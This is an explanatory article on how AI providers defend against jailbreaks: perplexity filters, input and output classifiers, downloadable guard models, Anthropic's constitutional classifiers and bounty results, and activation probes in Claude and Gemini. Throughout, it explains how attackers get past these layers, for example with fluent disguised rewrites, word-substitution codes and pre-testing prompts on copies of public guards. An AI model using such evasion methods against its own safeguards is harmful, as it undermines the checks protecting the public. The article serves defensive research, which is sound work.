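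Shi and colleagues tested the filter as one of several baseline defences, which doesn't establish that Gemini runs one in production. Outsiders can't easily find out, because a refusal caused by a perplexity filter may look like any other. Developers who build products on a model can add a similar check. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes one in LLM-Guard, a popular toolkit that detects gibberish with a trained model rather than a perplexity threshold.

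### Attackers who expect a filter

Zou and colleagues' prediction that attackers would get past such filters failed its first test. Jain and colleagues made the attacker's search favour low perplexity as well as compliance, but the windowed filter still caught about 80% of the resulting prompts. Giving low perplexity more weight made the attack useless.

Jain and colleagues correctly cautioned that this might reflect the weakness of the search methods available at the time. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports that a filter perfectly separated ordinary suffix attacks from natural prompts, but that attacks designed to pass the filter had much lower perplexity than natural prompts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) treats low perplexity as a de facto requirement for attacks.

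Keeping the scoring model secret gives only limited protection. Perplexities from different language models aren't directly comparable, so an attacker can't work out the exact threshold from a public model. But GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and the five models in the 2023 test all gave gibberish high scores, and fluent text tends to score low on any competent model. An attacker can therefore test prompts on a public model first and send only those that score well below any likely threshold.

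### Does the filter act on transfer?

The 2023 results allow a rough version of the test for a transfer-specific effect. Jain and colleagues optimised the suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, so the attacks on those models were direct, while the attack on Falcon was transferred. The filter reduced success from 79%, 96% and 70% respectively to zero. The proportional reduction was the same in all three cases, because gibberish scores high wherever the attacker developed it. (The attack rarely worked on ChatGLM or MPT even without a filter, so they add little.)

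Google DeepMind's figures lean slightly the other way. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the filter missed 10% of the transferred attacks and 32% of the direct ones, at a similar false positive rate. These figures cover one attack method on one model, and they measure how many emails the filter detected, not how many attacks succeeded. The attackers also didn't adapt to the filter, which the test requires an attacker with access to the target to do.

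Once attackers adapt, access to the target matters less against perplexity filters than against most defences. Someone with only a surrogate can also switch to readable prompts and score their perplexity on a public model. The filter therefore blocks unreadable transferred prompts but not readable ones. An attacker without access to the target can't confirm that a prompt got through, however, so it may matter how much a provider reveals about its filters.

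Even that benefit has probably shrunk since 2023. The gibberish suffixes that Hofer and colleagues transferred to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always failed, so a new filter on those models would have prevented few successful attacks.

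## Input and output classifiers

Input and output classifiers are built to catch harmful requests written in ordinary prose, which perplexity filters miss. The classifiers are usually language models smaller than the one they protect, and they score how harmful a text looks.

### Why a second model makes the attack harder

A suffix search on a surrogate looks for strings that make the surrogate comply. In a typical suffix attack, the harmful request still appears in plain words before the suffix, so an input classifier, a separate model that only labels prompts, has the information it needs to block the request. The suffix may happen to confuse the classifier too, but the attacker didn't select it for that.

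An output classifier is harder to fool because it doesn't receive the attacker's suffix, and any answer useful to the attacker contains the information the classifier is meant to detect. The attacker can still influence the output, since a model that complies with a harmful request will often also follow instructions about how to write the answer. But an attacker who has only a surrogate model has to guess which wording would get past the classifier.

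Providers can also use a transcript classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. This helps when an answer is hard to judge alone, such as a list of quantities and temperatures that could be for a cake or an explosive. But it also exposes the classifier to the attacker's text, so a prompt that got past the input classifier might get past this one too. In *STACK*, a study led by the AI safety group FAR.AI, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) therefore used output classifiers that read only the answer. They expect real services to include a transcript classifier as one component, for ambiguous answers.

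### How the layers combine

An attack on a service with both classifiers succeeds only if the prompt passes the input check ($I$), the model complies ($C$) and the answer passes the output check ($O$). The probability of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(I)\times P(C \mid I)\times P(O \mid I, C)$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The second factor is the chance that the model complies with a prompt that has already passed the input check. The third is the chance that the answer gets through, given that the prompt passed and the model complied. These can be very different from the rates a provider finds by testing each layer separately.

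Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 harmful prompts (all the numbers in this example are invented). In separate tests, the input classifier lets through 10% of the prompts, the model complies with 20% of the 10,000, and the output classifier lets through 10% of the harmful answers the prompts could produce. If the layers are independent, a prompt that gets past one has no better chance than any other of getting past the next. Then 1,000 prompts pass the input classifier, the model complies with 200 of those, and 20 answers reach the attacker, a success rate of 0.2%.

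Suppose 2,000 of the prompts are well disguised, perhaps as routine professional questions, and the other 8,000 are blunt. A disguised prompt has a 40% chance of passing each classifier and a 60% chance of getting the model to comply. For a blunt prompt, the chances are 2.5% and 10%. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the rates are still 10% for each classifier and 20% for the model.

| | Prompts | Pass the input check | Model complies | Answer passes the output check |
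|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Correlated layers, disguised prompts | 2,000 | 800 | 480 | 192 |
| Correlated layers, blunt prompts | 8,000 | 200 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Correlated layers, total | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 500 (50% of those) | 192.5 (38.5% of those) |

The success rate is now 1.9%, almost ten times what a provider would get by multiplying the separate rates. The input classifier removes nearly all the blunt prompts, so the later layers mostly face disguised ones, which they handle badly. Multiplying gives the right answer only with the conditional rates in the last row (10% × 50% × 38.5%).

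A successful attack must pass every layer, so the overall success rate can't exceed the lowest of the layers' separate rates, which is 10% here. It would reach 10% if every prompt that fooled one classifier also fooled the other and the model. Separate tests therefore show only that the overall rate is between zero and 10%.

Attackers also don't send a representative mix of prompts. An attacker who notices that disguising prompts helps will stop sending blunt ones, and the success rate per attempt becomes 40% × 60% × 40%, or 9.6%.

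Some correlation between the layers' failures is hard to avoid, because a request that is ambiguous to one layer tends to be ambiguous to all of them. Building two layers from the same pre-trained model or the same training examples is likely to add more. Failures can also be negatively correlated, because a request disguised heavily enough to fool a classifier may leave the main model unsure what the attacker wants, making its answer useless to the attacker. To find out which effect is larger, a provider has to attack the whole pipeline and count the harmful answers that come out.

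### Thresholds and false positives

A classifier's score becomes a decision only when the provider sets a threshold. In McKenzie and colleagues' notation, the input classifier gives the prompt $q$ a score $f_q(q)$ between 0 and 1, and the output classifier gives the answer $r$ a score $f_r(r)$. The user receives the answer only if

$$f_q(q) < t_q \quad \text{and} \quad f_r(r) < t_r$$

Lowering either threshold, $t_q$ or $t_r$, catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. When attacks are rare, the extra harmless requests blocked far outnumber the extra attacks caught, as with perplexity filters.

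A hypothetical service has a million users who each send ten requests a day, and 1,000 of those ten million requests are attacks. The table uses invented error rates to show how one classifier might perform at three thresholds. It assumes that false positives are spread randomly across users.

| Threshold | Attacks caught per day | Harmless requests blocked per day | Harmless users blocked at least once that day | Share of blocked requests that are attacks |
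|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 (70%) | 5,000 (0.05%) | 5,000 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 900 (90%) | 50,000 (0.5%) | 49,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 980 (98%) | 500,000 (5%) | 400,000 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from the highest value to the lowest stops 280 more attacks a day but blocks 495,000 more harmless requests, or about 1,770 for each extra attack stopped. Even at the highest threshold, about seven out of eight blocked requests are harmless, so a single block is weak evidence that a user means harm.

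A second classifier can add false positives. If two classifiers each block 0.5% of harmless requests, together they block about 1% when their errors don't overlap, but only 0.5% when they block the same requests. Classifiers that fail on different attacks protect best together, but they may also annoy the most customers by blocking more harmless requests.

In practice, false positives are also not spread evenly across users. Toxicology lecturers and security engineers write about dangerous subjects every day, so they will trigger the classifier far more often than someone who wants help with a cover letter. A provider can limit this by applying its strictest thresholds to only a few severe harms or by sending flagged requests to a further check, as with perplexity filters.

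### Guard models that anyone can download

A company that doesn't want to train its own classifier can download a guard model, an open-weight model built for this job. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, checks inputs and outputs for a range of safety risks. Google made ShieldGemma by fine-tuning its open-weight model Gemma 2.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two downloadable models, named 120b and 20b for their approximate size in billions of parameters, that label content under a policy supplied by the developer. The model reads the policy and the content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a label. The developer can read the reasoning and set how much of it the model does. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the models can classify user messages, answers or whole chats, so the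 same model can serve as both an input and an output classifier. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, while GPT-5 scored 43.2%. These are accuracy scores on a demanding test and can't be converted into a miss rate for any one kind of harm. Maginative also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models when developers lack enough examples to train a classifier, when a subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or when good, explainable labels matter more than speed.

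TechInformed notes that reasoning models can take too much compute and time to run constantly, and Maginative reports that OpenAI has spent up to 16% of total compute on safety reasoning in some recent launches. A service with heavy traffic therefore has good reason to use a reasoning model only for cases that a small classifier flags as doubtful.

### How guard models performed in a pipeline

McKenzie and colleagues compared several open-weight guards by placing each one before and after the same main model, Qwen3-14B. Each guard had to be smaller than the main model, as it normally would be in a commercial service. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of a set of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high for most applications. At that rate, the service imagined above would turn away 1.5 million harmless requests a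 day. A provider that set its threshold to refuse fewer harmless requests would stop fewer attacks than the study found.

The researchers ran three existing attacks that had not been adapted to any classifier, with several attempts at each request. An attack succeeded if any attempt drew an answer that the grader, a language model, gave its highest score for harmfulness. Vague or half-useful answers didn't count. There were two sets of requests:

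- StrongREJECT has 313 requests on subjects such as illegal goods, violence, harassment and disinformation.
- ClearHarm has requests for help with severe harm that have no plausible innocent use.

Many of the pipelines did very poorly. Surprisingly, most were easier to defeat on ClearHarm, the dataset where mistakes matter most, than on StrongREJECT. ShieldGemma did best of the existing guards against the strongest attack, which rewrites requests in persuasive language, and was competitive against the other two attacks.

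A much simpler classifier outperformed them all. The researchers prompted the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the model Google had used to make ShieldGemma, with instructions and a few worked examples, without training it further. None of the three attacks succeeded on any ClearHarm request when the pipeline used this classifier. A similar classifier built on Qwen3 also reduced the persuasive attack's success rate on ClearHarm to zero.

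That result shows the weakness of existing guards more than it shows that the problem is solved. It also depends on the kind of request. Persuasive rewriting remained the most effective attack on StrongREJECT, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect this is because many of its requests have both harmful and legitimate uses. A rewritten request can look innocent, and the answer can look like responsible advice, so the input and output checks fail for the same reason, as in the worked example's correlation. Classifiers should therefore protect best in domains where a provider can draw a clear line between allowed and forbidden content, which is the idea behind classifiers trained from written rules.

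The zeros also came from attacks that weren't designed to get past the classifiers. When the researchers designed attacks against the whole pipeline, success on ClearHarm reached 33% for attacks developed on a different pipeline. It reached 71% when the attacker could query the target and see which layer blocked each attempt.

These two figures make it possible to test whether the classifiers act on transfer itself. Both attackers had the same requests, the same grader and 40 rewrites of each request. They also used the same method against the main model, and it needed no access to that model, so their success rates without classifiers would be the same. That shared rate was above 71%, since the best attack on the full pipeline did worse than plain persuasive rewriting on the unprotected model. The classifiers therefore cut the surrogate-only attacker's success by more than half, and the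 other attacker's by 29% at most. By this test, they act partly on transfer itself.

The true gap may be larger, because the researchers saved time by picking their best transferred attacks based on tests against the target's separate classifiers, which a real attacker with access only to the surrogate couldn't do. But they tested transfer between only one pair of pipelines, and an attacker with a closer surrogate might do better.

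Text that helped a prompt get past the classifiers sometimes made the main model's answer less helpful or less relevant, which is why even the 71% success rate was lower than the rate on the unprotected model.

These results could differ in a chat service, which usually shows an answer while the model is still writing it. The classifiers in the study read each answer only when it was complete. A provider can check the text as it appears, though a user may then see the start of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it. McKenzie and colleagues point out that someone could piece such fragments together over several requests. But their own transferred attack would have failed against a classifier that checks text as it appears.

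### When the attacker has a copy of the guard

If a closed service uses a public guard model without changes, an attacker can download an exact copy and have white-box access to the guard, even though the main model remains hidden.

A copy of the input classifier affects $P(I)$ more than any other factor in the formula. An attacker can test prompts on the copy and send only those that pass, which brings $P(I)$ close to 1 and leaves only the main model's refusals and the output check to stop the attack. A copy of an output classifier is somewhat less useful, because that classifier judges the closed model's answers, which the attacker can get only by querying the service.

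A developer can still keep some details private, such as which guard it uses and where it sets the threshold. A secret threshold helps as little here as it does with perplexity filters. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy can also be secret, though some developers will use a public one. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made policies written as prompts for this guard, and a service that adopts them unchanged relies on a public policy as well as public weights. That may be acceptable for protecting teenagers from unsuitable content, where few users will mount a technical attack, but it would be a poor choice for guarding against biological weapons.

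How much protection a secret policy adds is uncertain. In the STACK study, the transferred attacks were developed against classifiers with a different base model and much simpler instructions than the target's, and a third of the attacks still worked. An attacker who has the target's base model and lacks only its instructions presumably has a better chance.

McKenzie and colleagues advise providers not to expose their classifiers or closely related models, either as open weights or through a separate moderation API. They also recommend making the classifier different from anything an attacker could download, by fine-tuning it on private data or starting from a pre-trained model that isn't public. Even a small change may help. In *Snare*, a trained adapter helped against suffixes, although the study tested models' own refusals rather than classifiers. An attacker can still try to imitate a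 hidden classifier from its decisions, but that requires queries, which the provider can see.

This advice conflicts with the case for releasing guards. Small companies and hobbyists may have no classifier without them, and outside researchers can study and improve a public guard. OpenAI faced this conflict with gpt-oss-safeguard, which TechInformed reports is based on the Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses internally. Models that share an approach can still have different weaknesses, and OpenAI fine-tuned the public version from its open-weight gpt-oss models. Only OpenAI can directly measure how well an attack on one works on the other.

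### Refusals by the API and refusals by the model

Comparisons between closed and open models often can't distinguish a classifier's refusals from the main model's. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines four public evaluations with a new one, which tests whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Each model's score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

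Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested closed models through their developers' own APIs, with whatever classifiers those developers run, and ran open-weight models locally without classifiers. This matches what a motivated attacker would face, since someone who has downloaded a model has no reason to add one. However, a closed model's score reflects the whole service, including any classifiers, while an open model's score reflects only its training, so a gap between them is not evidence that the closed model's developer trained it better.

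For that reason, Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. These counts show which layer refused, but not how much each one contributed, because the model never receives the requests that an input classifier blocks. Suppose the classifier blocks 70 of 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 25 of the remaining 30. The count is 70 refusals by the API and 25 by the model, regardless of how many of the 100 the model would have refused alone. If it would have refused 25, the classifier reduced the number of harmful answers from 75 to 5, but if it would have refused 90, the reduction was only from 10 to 5.

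Evaluators can tell these cases apart by running the same requests with the classifiers off, which generally requires the provider's cooperation. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra this way. On its screening-evasion benchmark, the early version would have depended on the classifiers for almost all its protection, while the classifiers had nothing to add to the updated version's own protection. They could still help against a jailbreak that gets past the updated model's training.

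## Constitutional classifiers and probes on the model's own activations

McKenzie and colleagues' results suggested that classifiers protect best where a provider can draw a clear line between allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had already built a method that relies on writing that line down. A year later, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a kind of classifier that outsiders can't download or copy, because it works on the closed model's own activations.

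### From written rules to training examples

The method comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a list of harmful and harmless categories in plain language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues turned the list into a classifier in five steps:

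1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Automated tools multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
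5. The researchers add ordinary requests and answers from contractors, then fine-tune a language model on the whole collection to tell harmful from harmless.

The harmless categories keep the classifier from learning to flag every mention of chemistry. Because the rules are in plain language, the provider can respond to a new threat by editing them, generating new examples and retraining the classifier.

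Steps 3 and 4 matter most for transferred attacks because a prompt in a publicly known jailbreak style resembles the classifier's training data, even if nobody has sent that exact prompt to the service before.

### Stopping an answer partway

The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier checks the whole prompt. Its training also covers prompts that set up a code between the user and the model, since a coded answer might get past the output classifier.

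The output classifier receives only the answer. It produces a score after every token, and the service cuts the answer off as soon as a score crosses the threshold. Training it is awkward because each label describes a finished answer, while the classifier has to judge unfinished ones. If $z_t$ is the raw score after token $t$, the predicted probability that the finished answer will be harmful is

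$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. While it is 0, each token's score counts separately, which keeps early training stable. Once it reaches 1, only the highest score so far counts, as in real use, where one high score ends the answer and the service can't reverse the decision.

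### Two systems, two sets of results

The paper's best-known numbers come from two different systems. Human attackers spent thousands of hours trying to break a prototype that refused far too many requests to be sold as a product. The low refusal rate and moderate compute overhead were measured on a later version, which the researchers tested only with automated attacks.

| | Prototype | Later version |
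|---|---|---|
| Classifiers fine-tuned from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Forbidden content | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | Automated jailbreak prompts |
| Refusals | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computing cost | High | 23.7% |

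Anthropic invited 405 people to test the prototype in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if its score for detail was at least half the average score of those unsafeguarded answers.

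None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at that level, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five, and no participant had answers to more than six across all their reports. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based partly on their own accounts of their time.

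Many reports scored highly without really defeating the classifiers. Some participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the content the grader checked for. One report did seem to achieve a universal jailbreak, but it benefited from a software bug that released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A provider therefore has to test the whole service, including whether it stops sending text once the classifier flags an answer.

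The researchers also reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts with different defenses switched on. Prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude's refusal training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% rate is low because many participants had changed the meaning of their requests to get past the classifiers. As a result, even a model with no refusal training gave sufficiently harmful answers only 16% of the time.

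The later version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 random conversations, which is about 19 extra refusals and isn't statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise on chemistry questions, as one would expect from a chemical-weapons classifier.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try for a week to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was a borderline case. The most successful strategies generally disguised the request or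 the answer.

The conditions favoured the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while someone making a real weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Still, public testers found a universal jailbreak within a week, which paid testers had not done in two months against the much stricter prototype.

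### Why an answer needs its context

Anthropic's next paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), attributes many of the remaining failures to the separation between the two classifiers. If a prompt tells the model to replace dangerous words with innocent ones, the answer can look harmless to the output classifier, which doesn't see the prompt. The input classifier may also miss a harmful request whose parts are scattered through a long, ordinary document.

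Such disguises also tend to make the model's answers worse, as in the STACK study. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on very hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one of these attacks and to 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worried about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which first judges the prompt and then judges the answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated. Like a transcript classifier, it exposes the output check to the attacker's text, but Cunningham and colleagues' red-teaming results suggest that the risk was worth taking.

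A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The older pair of classifiers had 13 in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. With counts this small, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would turn up about a quarter of the time even if the two systems were equally easy to break. The two systems also protected different Claude models.

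The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the older pair, largely because a bigger model now had to follow every answer.

### What a cascade saves

A cascade reduces this compute by running a small classifier on everything and a better one that needs more compute only on what the first one flags. The first stage can have many false positives because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

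If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first stage passes on a fraction $e$ of exchanges, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, and the strong classifier uses 3 units of compute on each one. The small classifier uses a third as much, as in Cunningham and colleagues' system, and passes about 10% of exchanges to the strong classifier. In the last row, a probe replaces the small classifier. It uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%.

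| Design | First stage | Second stage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier on everything | None | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Small classifier, then strong | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Probe, then strong classifier | About 0 | 165,000 | About 165,000 |

In the middle row, the small first-stage classifier accounts for 77% of the total compute, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Improving the second stage would therefore help little, and the obvious next step is to reduce the compute used by the first. Using the probe cuts compute by a factor of 7.9, close to the eightfold reduction in the paper.

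Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with the exchange classifier, but part of that reduction comes from newer models and more efficient software. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold.

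The second stage of a cascade can't stop an attack it never receives. If the first stage sends 98% of attacks to the second, and the second blocks 95% of those, the system stops about 93%. Improving the second stage can't raise that above 98%. Cunningham and colleagues set their small classifier to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming, but an unfamiliar attack may not resemble those.

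### How a linear probe works

A model computes many thousands of activations for every token and normally discards them. An activation probe reuses them to detect harmful content. In a linear probe, the simplest kind, the probability of harm at token $t$ is

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

where $a_t$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of learned weights of the same length, and $b$ is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and the constant, and passes the sum through the sigmoid. With activations of 1, 2 and 1.5, weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, and a constant of −1, the sum is 0.6, which gives a probability of about 65%.

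A real probe has far more weights. Anthropic's uses activations from every layer of the model, and using fewer layers made it less accurate. The probe still takes very little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

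Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the researchers average the raw scores, $z_t = w^\top a_t + b$, over the last 16 tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −4. The last token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 scores is −3.25, which gives 4%. The live system replaces the window with a running average that moves part of the way towards each new score, so the service only has to store one number.

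Some harmful exchanges start with harmless text. If every token in them counted equally, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings as harmful. The training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) therefore weights each position in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, so positions with high scores count most. A harmless start to a harmful exchange then adds little to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

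On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's than a second text classifier's did. As expected when layered defences make different mistakes, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, even though the probe uses much less compute.

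### The combined system

In the final version, the probe checks every exchange. If its score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also judges the exchange, and a weighted average of the two raw scores decides:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

During December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% in the first paper, but most of the improvement doesn't seem to come from the new design. Their rebuilt version of the older pair of classifiers refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. The probe therefore mainly makes the system cheaper to run, and it may also make it more resistant to attack.

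Red-teamers tested the combined system for an estimated 1,736 hours, using about 198,000 queries. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got answers to all eight target questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

That claim is narrower than "no universal jailbreak" might suggest. The one vulnerability must have worked on six or seven of the eight questions, and the paper elsewhere defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions. The comparison with the older pair again rests on few events, so equally robust systems would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. An earlier test of the cascade without a probe is also a reason for caution. Bounty participants found no attack that matched an unguarded model on every question, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks,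 with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put probes into its public Gemini service to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that whether a probe works at all can depend on how it combines its scores for individual tokens.

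Simple probes average the scores over the whole prompt, so they miss a short harmful request inside a very long document, much as a perplexity filter can miss a suffix at the end of a long prompt. The researchers' preferred probe computes a weighted average over every ten-token window and keeps the highest. The table compares it with a simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to act as a classifier.

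| Detector | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Public jailbreaks missed | Fluent rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

One probe that used the single highest token score instead of a window average caught every attack in the long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones. Training on long prompts also solved the problem for one design, at 22 times the training cost.

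Google's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. It allows prompts with very low probe scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model to decide. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error are wide.

The public jailbreaks in the table are the closest here to transferred attacks. The researchers applied a fixed list of techniques, including the kind of suffix that Zou and colleagues used, to the harmful requests in one of their test sets. The window-based probe missed 8.6% of those requests in their original form but only 2.4% after the jailbreaks were applied, so the jailbreaks made the requests easier to detect.

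The fluent rewrites of similar requests got past the same probe 42.5% of the time. Another model wrote each one in a single pass, although the researchers had used an automated search to improve that model's instructions. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### What a surrogate lacks, and what it may share

An attacker with only a surrogate model can't run a closed model's probe, because the probe's weights and the activations it needs as input are both private. Even a stolen probe would not work directly on the surrogate, whose activations have different meanings and may differ in number.

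The attacker could train a probe on the surrogate and look for prompts that the probe misses. Whether those prompts would also get past the closed model's probe depends on how similarly the two models represent harm. Models learn from much of the same text, so their representations likely overlap to some extent. But Angell et al. and Wertheizer et al. got different results on how well similarity predicts transfer. Neither study tested probes, so it is still unknown how well an attack on one model's probe works against another's.

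An attacker can also fool a probe without knowing its weights, because some requests are ambiguous to any reader. If one model classifies a dangerous question as routine security work, another may well do the same. The results for fluent rewrites on Gemini fit this explanation and suggest that secrecy protects a probe better against strings tuned to one model's internals than against well-disguised prose.

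Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. But researchers with white-box access to open models have found inputs that hide harmful behaviour from activation probes, so the protection that probes give a closed model depends heavily on keeping its parameters private.

### Fable 5: a wide margin and a weaker model behind it

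Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, uses such classifiers to guard an unusually dangerous underlying model. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and for work that could speed up frontier AI development.

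In cybersecurity, the same request can come from a criminal or from the person defending a company against one. Anthropic therefore divides cyber use into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known defenders |
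| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The line between the two dual-use categories depends partly on what other models can do. If a widely available model can already find a software flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it protects nobody and hinders people trying to fix it.

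Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one has to look very clearly safe to get through. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.9 (the scores here are invented). With a threshold of 0.7, a disguise has to lower the score by more than 0.2, but with a threshold of 0.4 it has to lower it by more than 0.5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing it would frustrate users. The margin also means that many small bypasses only unblock requests that were probably harmless anyway.

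When one of the new classifiers blocks a request, a weaker model answers it and the user gets a notice. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as lacking the reasoning ability to complete such high-risk requests. The fallback makes false positives less harmful, since a student with an innocent question still gets an answer. It also makes a failed attack less useful, because the attacker gets only what the weaker model can provide, which may already be available from an open-weight model.

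An attacker who gets a model to comply therefore hasn't necessarily gotten its full abilities past the classifiers. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. At the end of June, after another reported bypass led to a temporary suspension and a new classifier, Anthropic said nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak.

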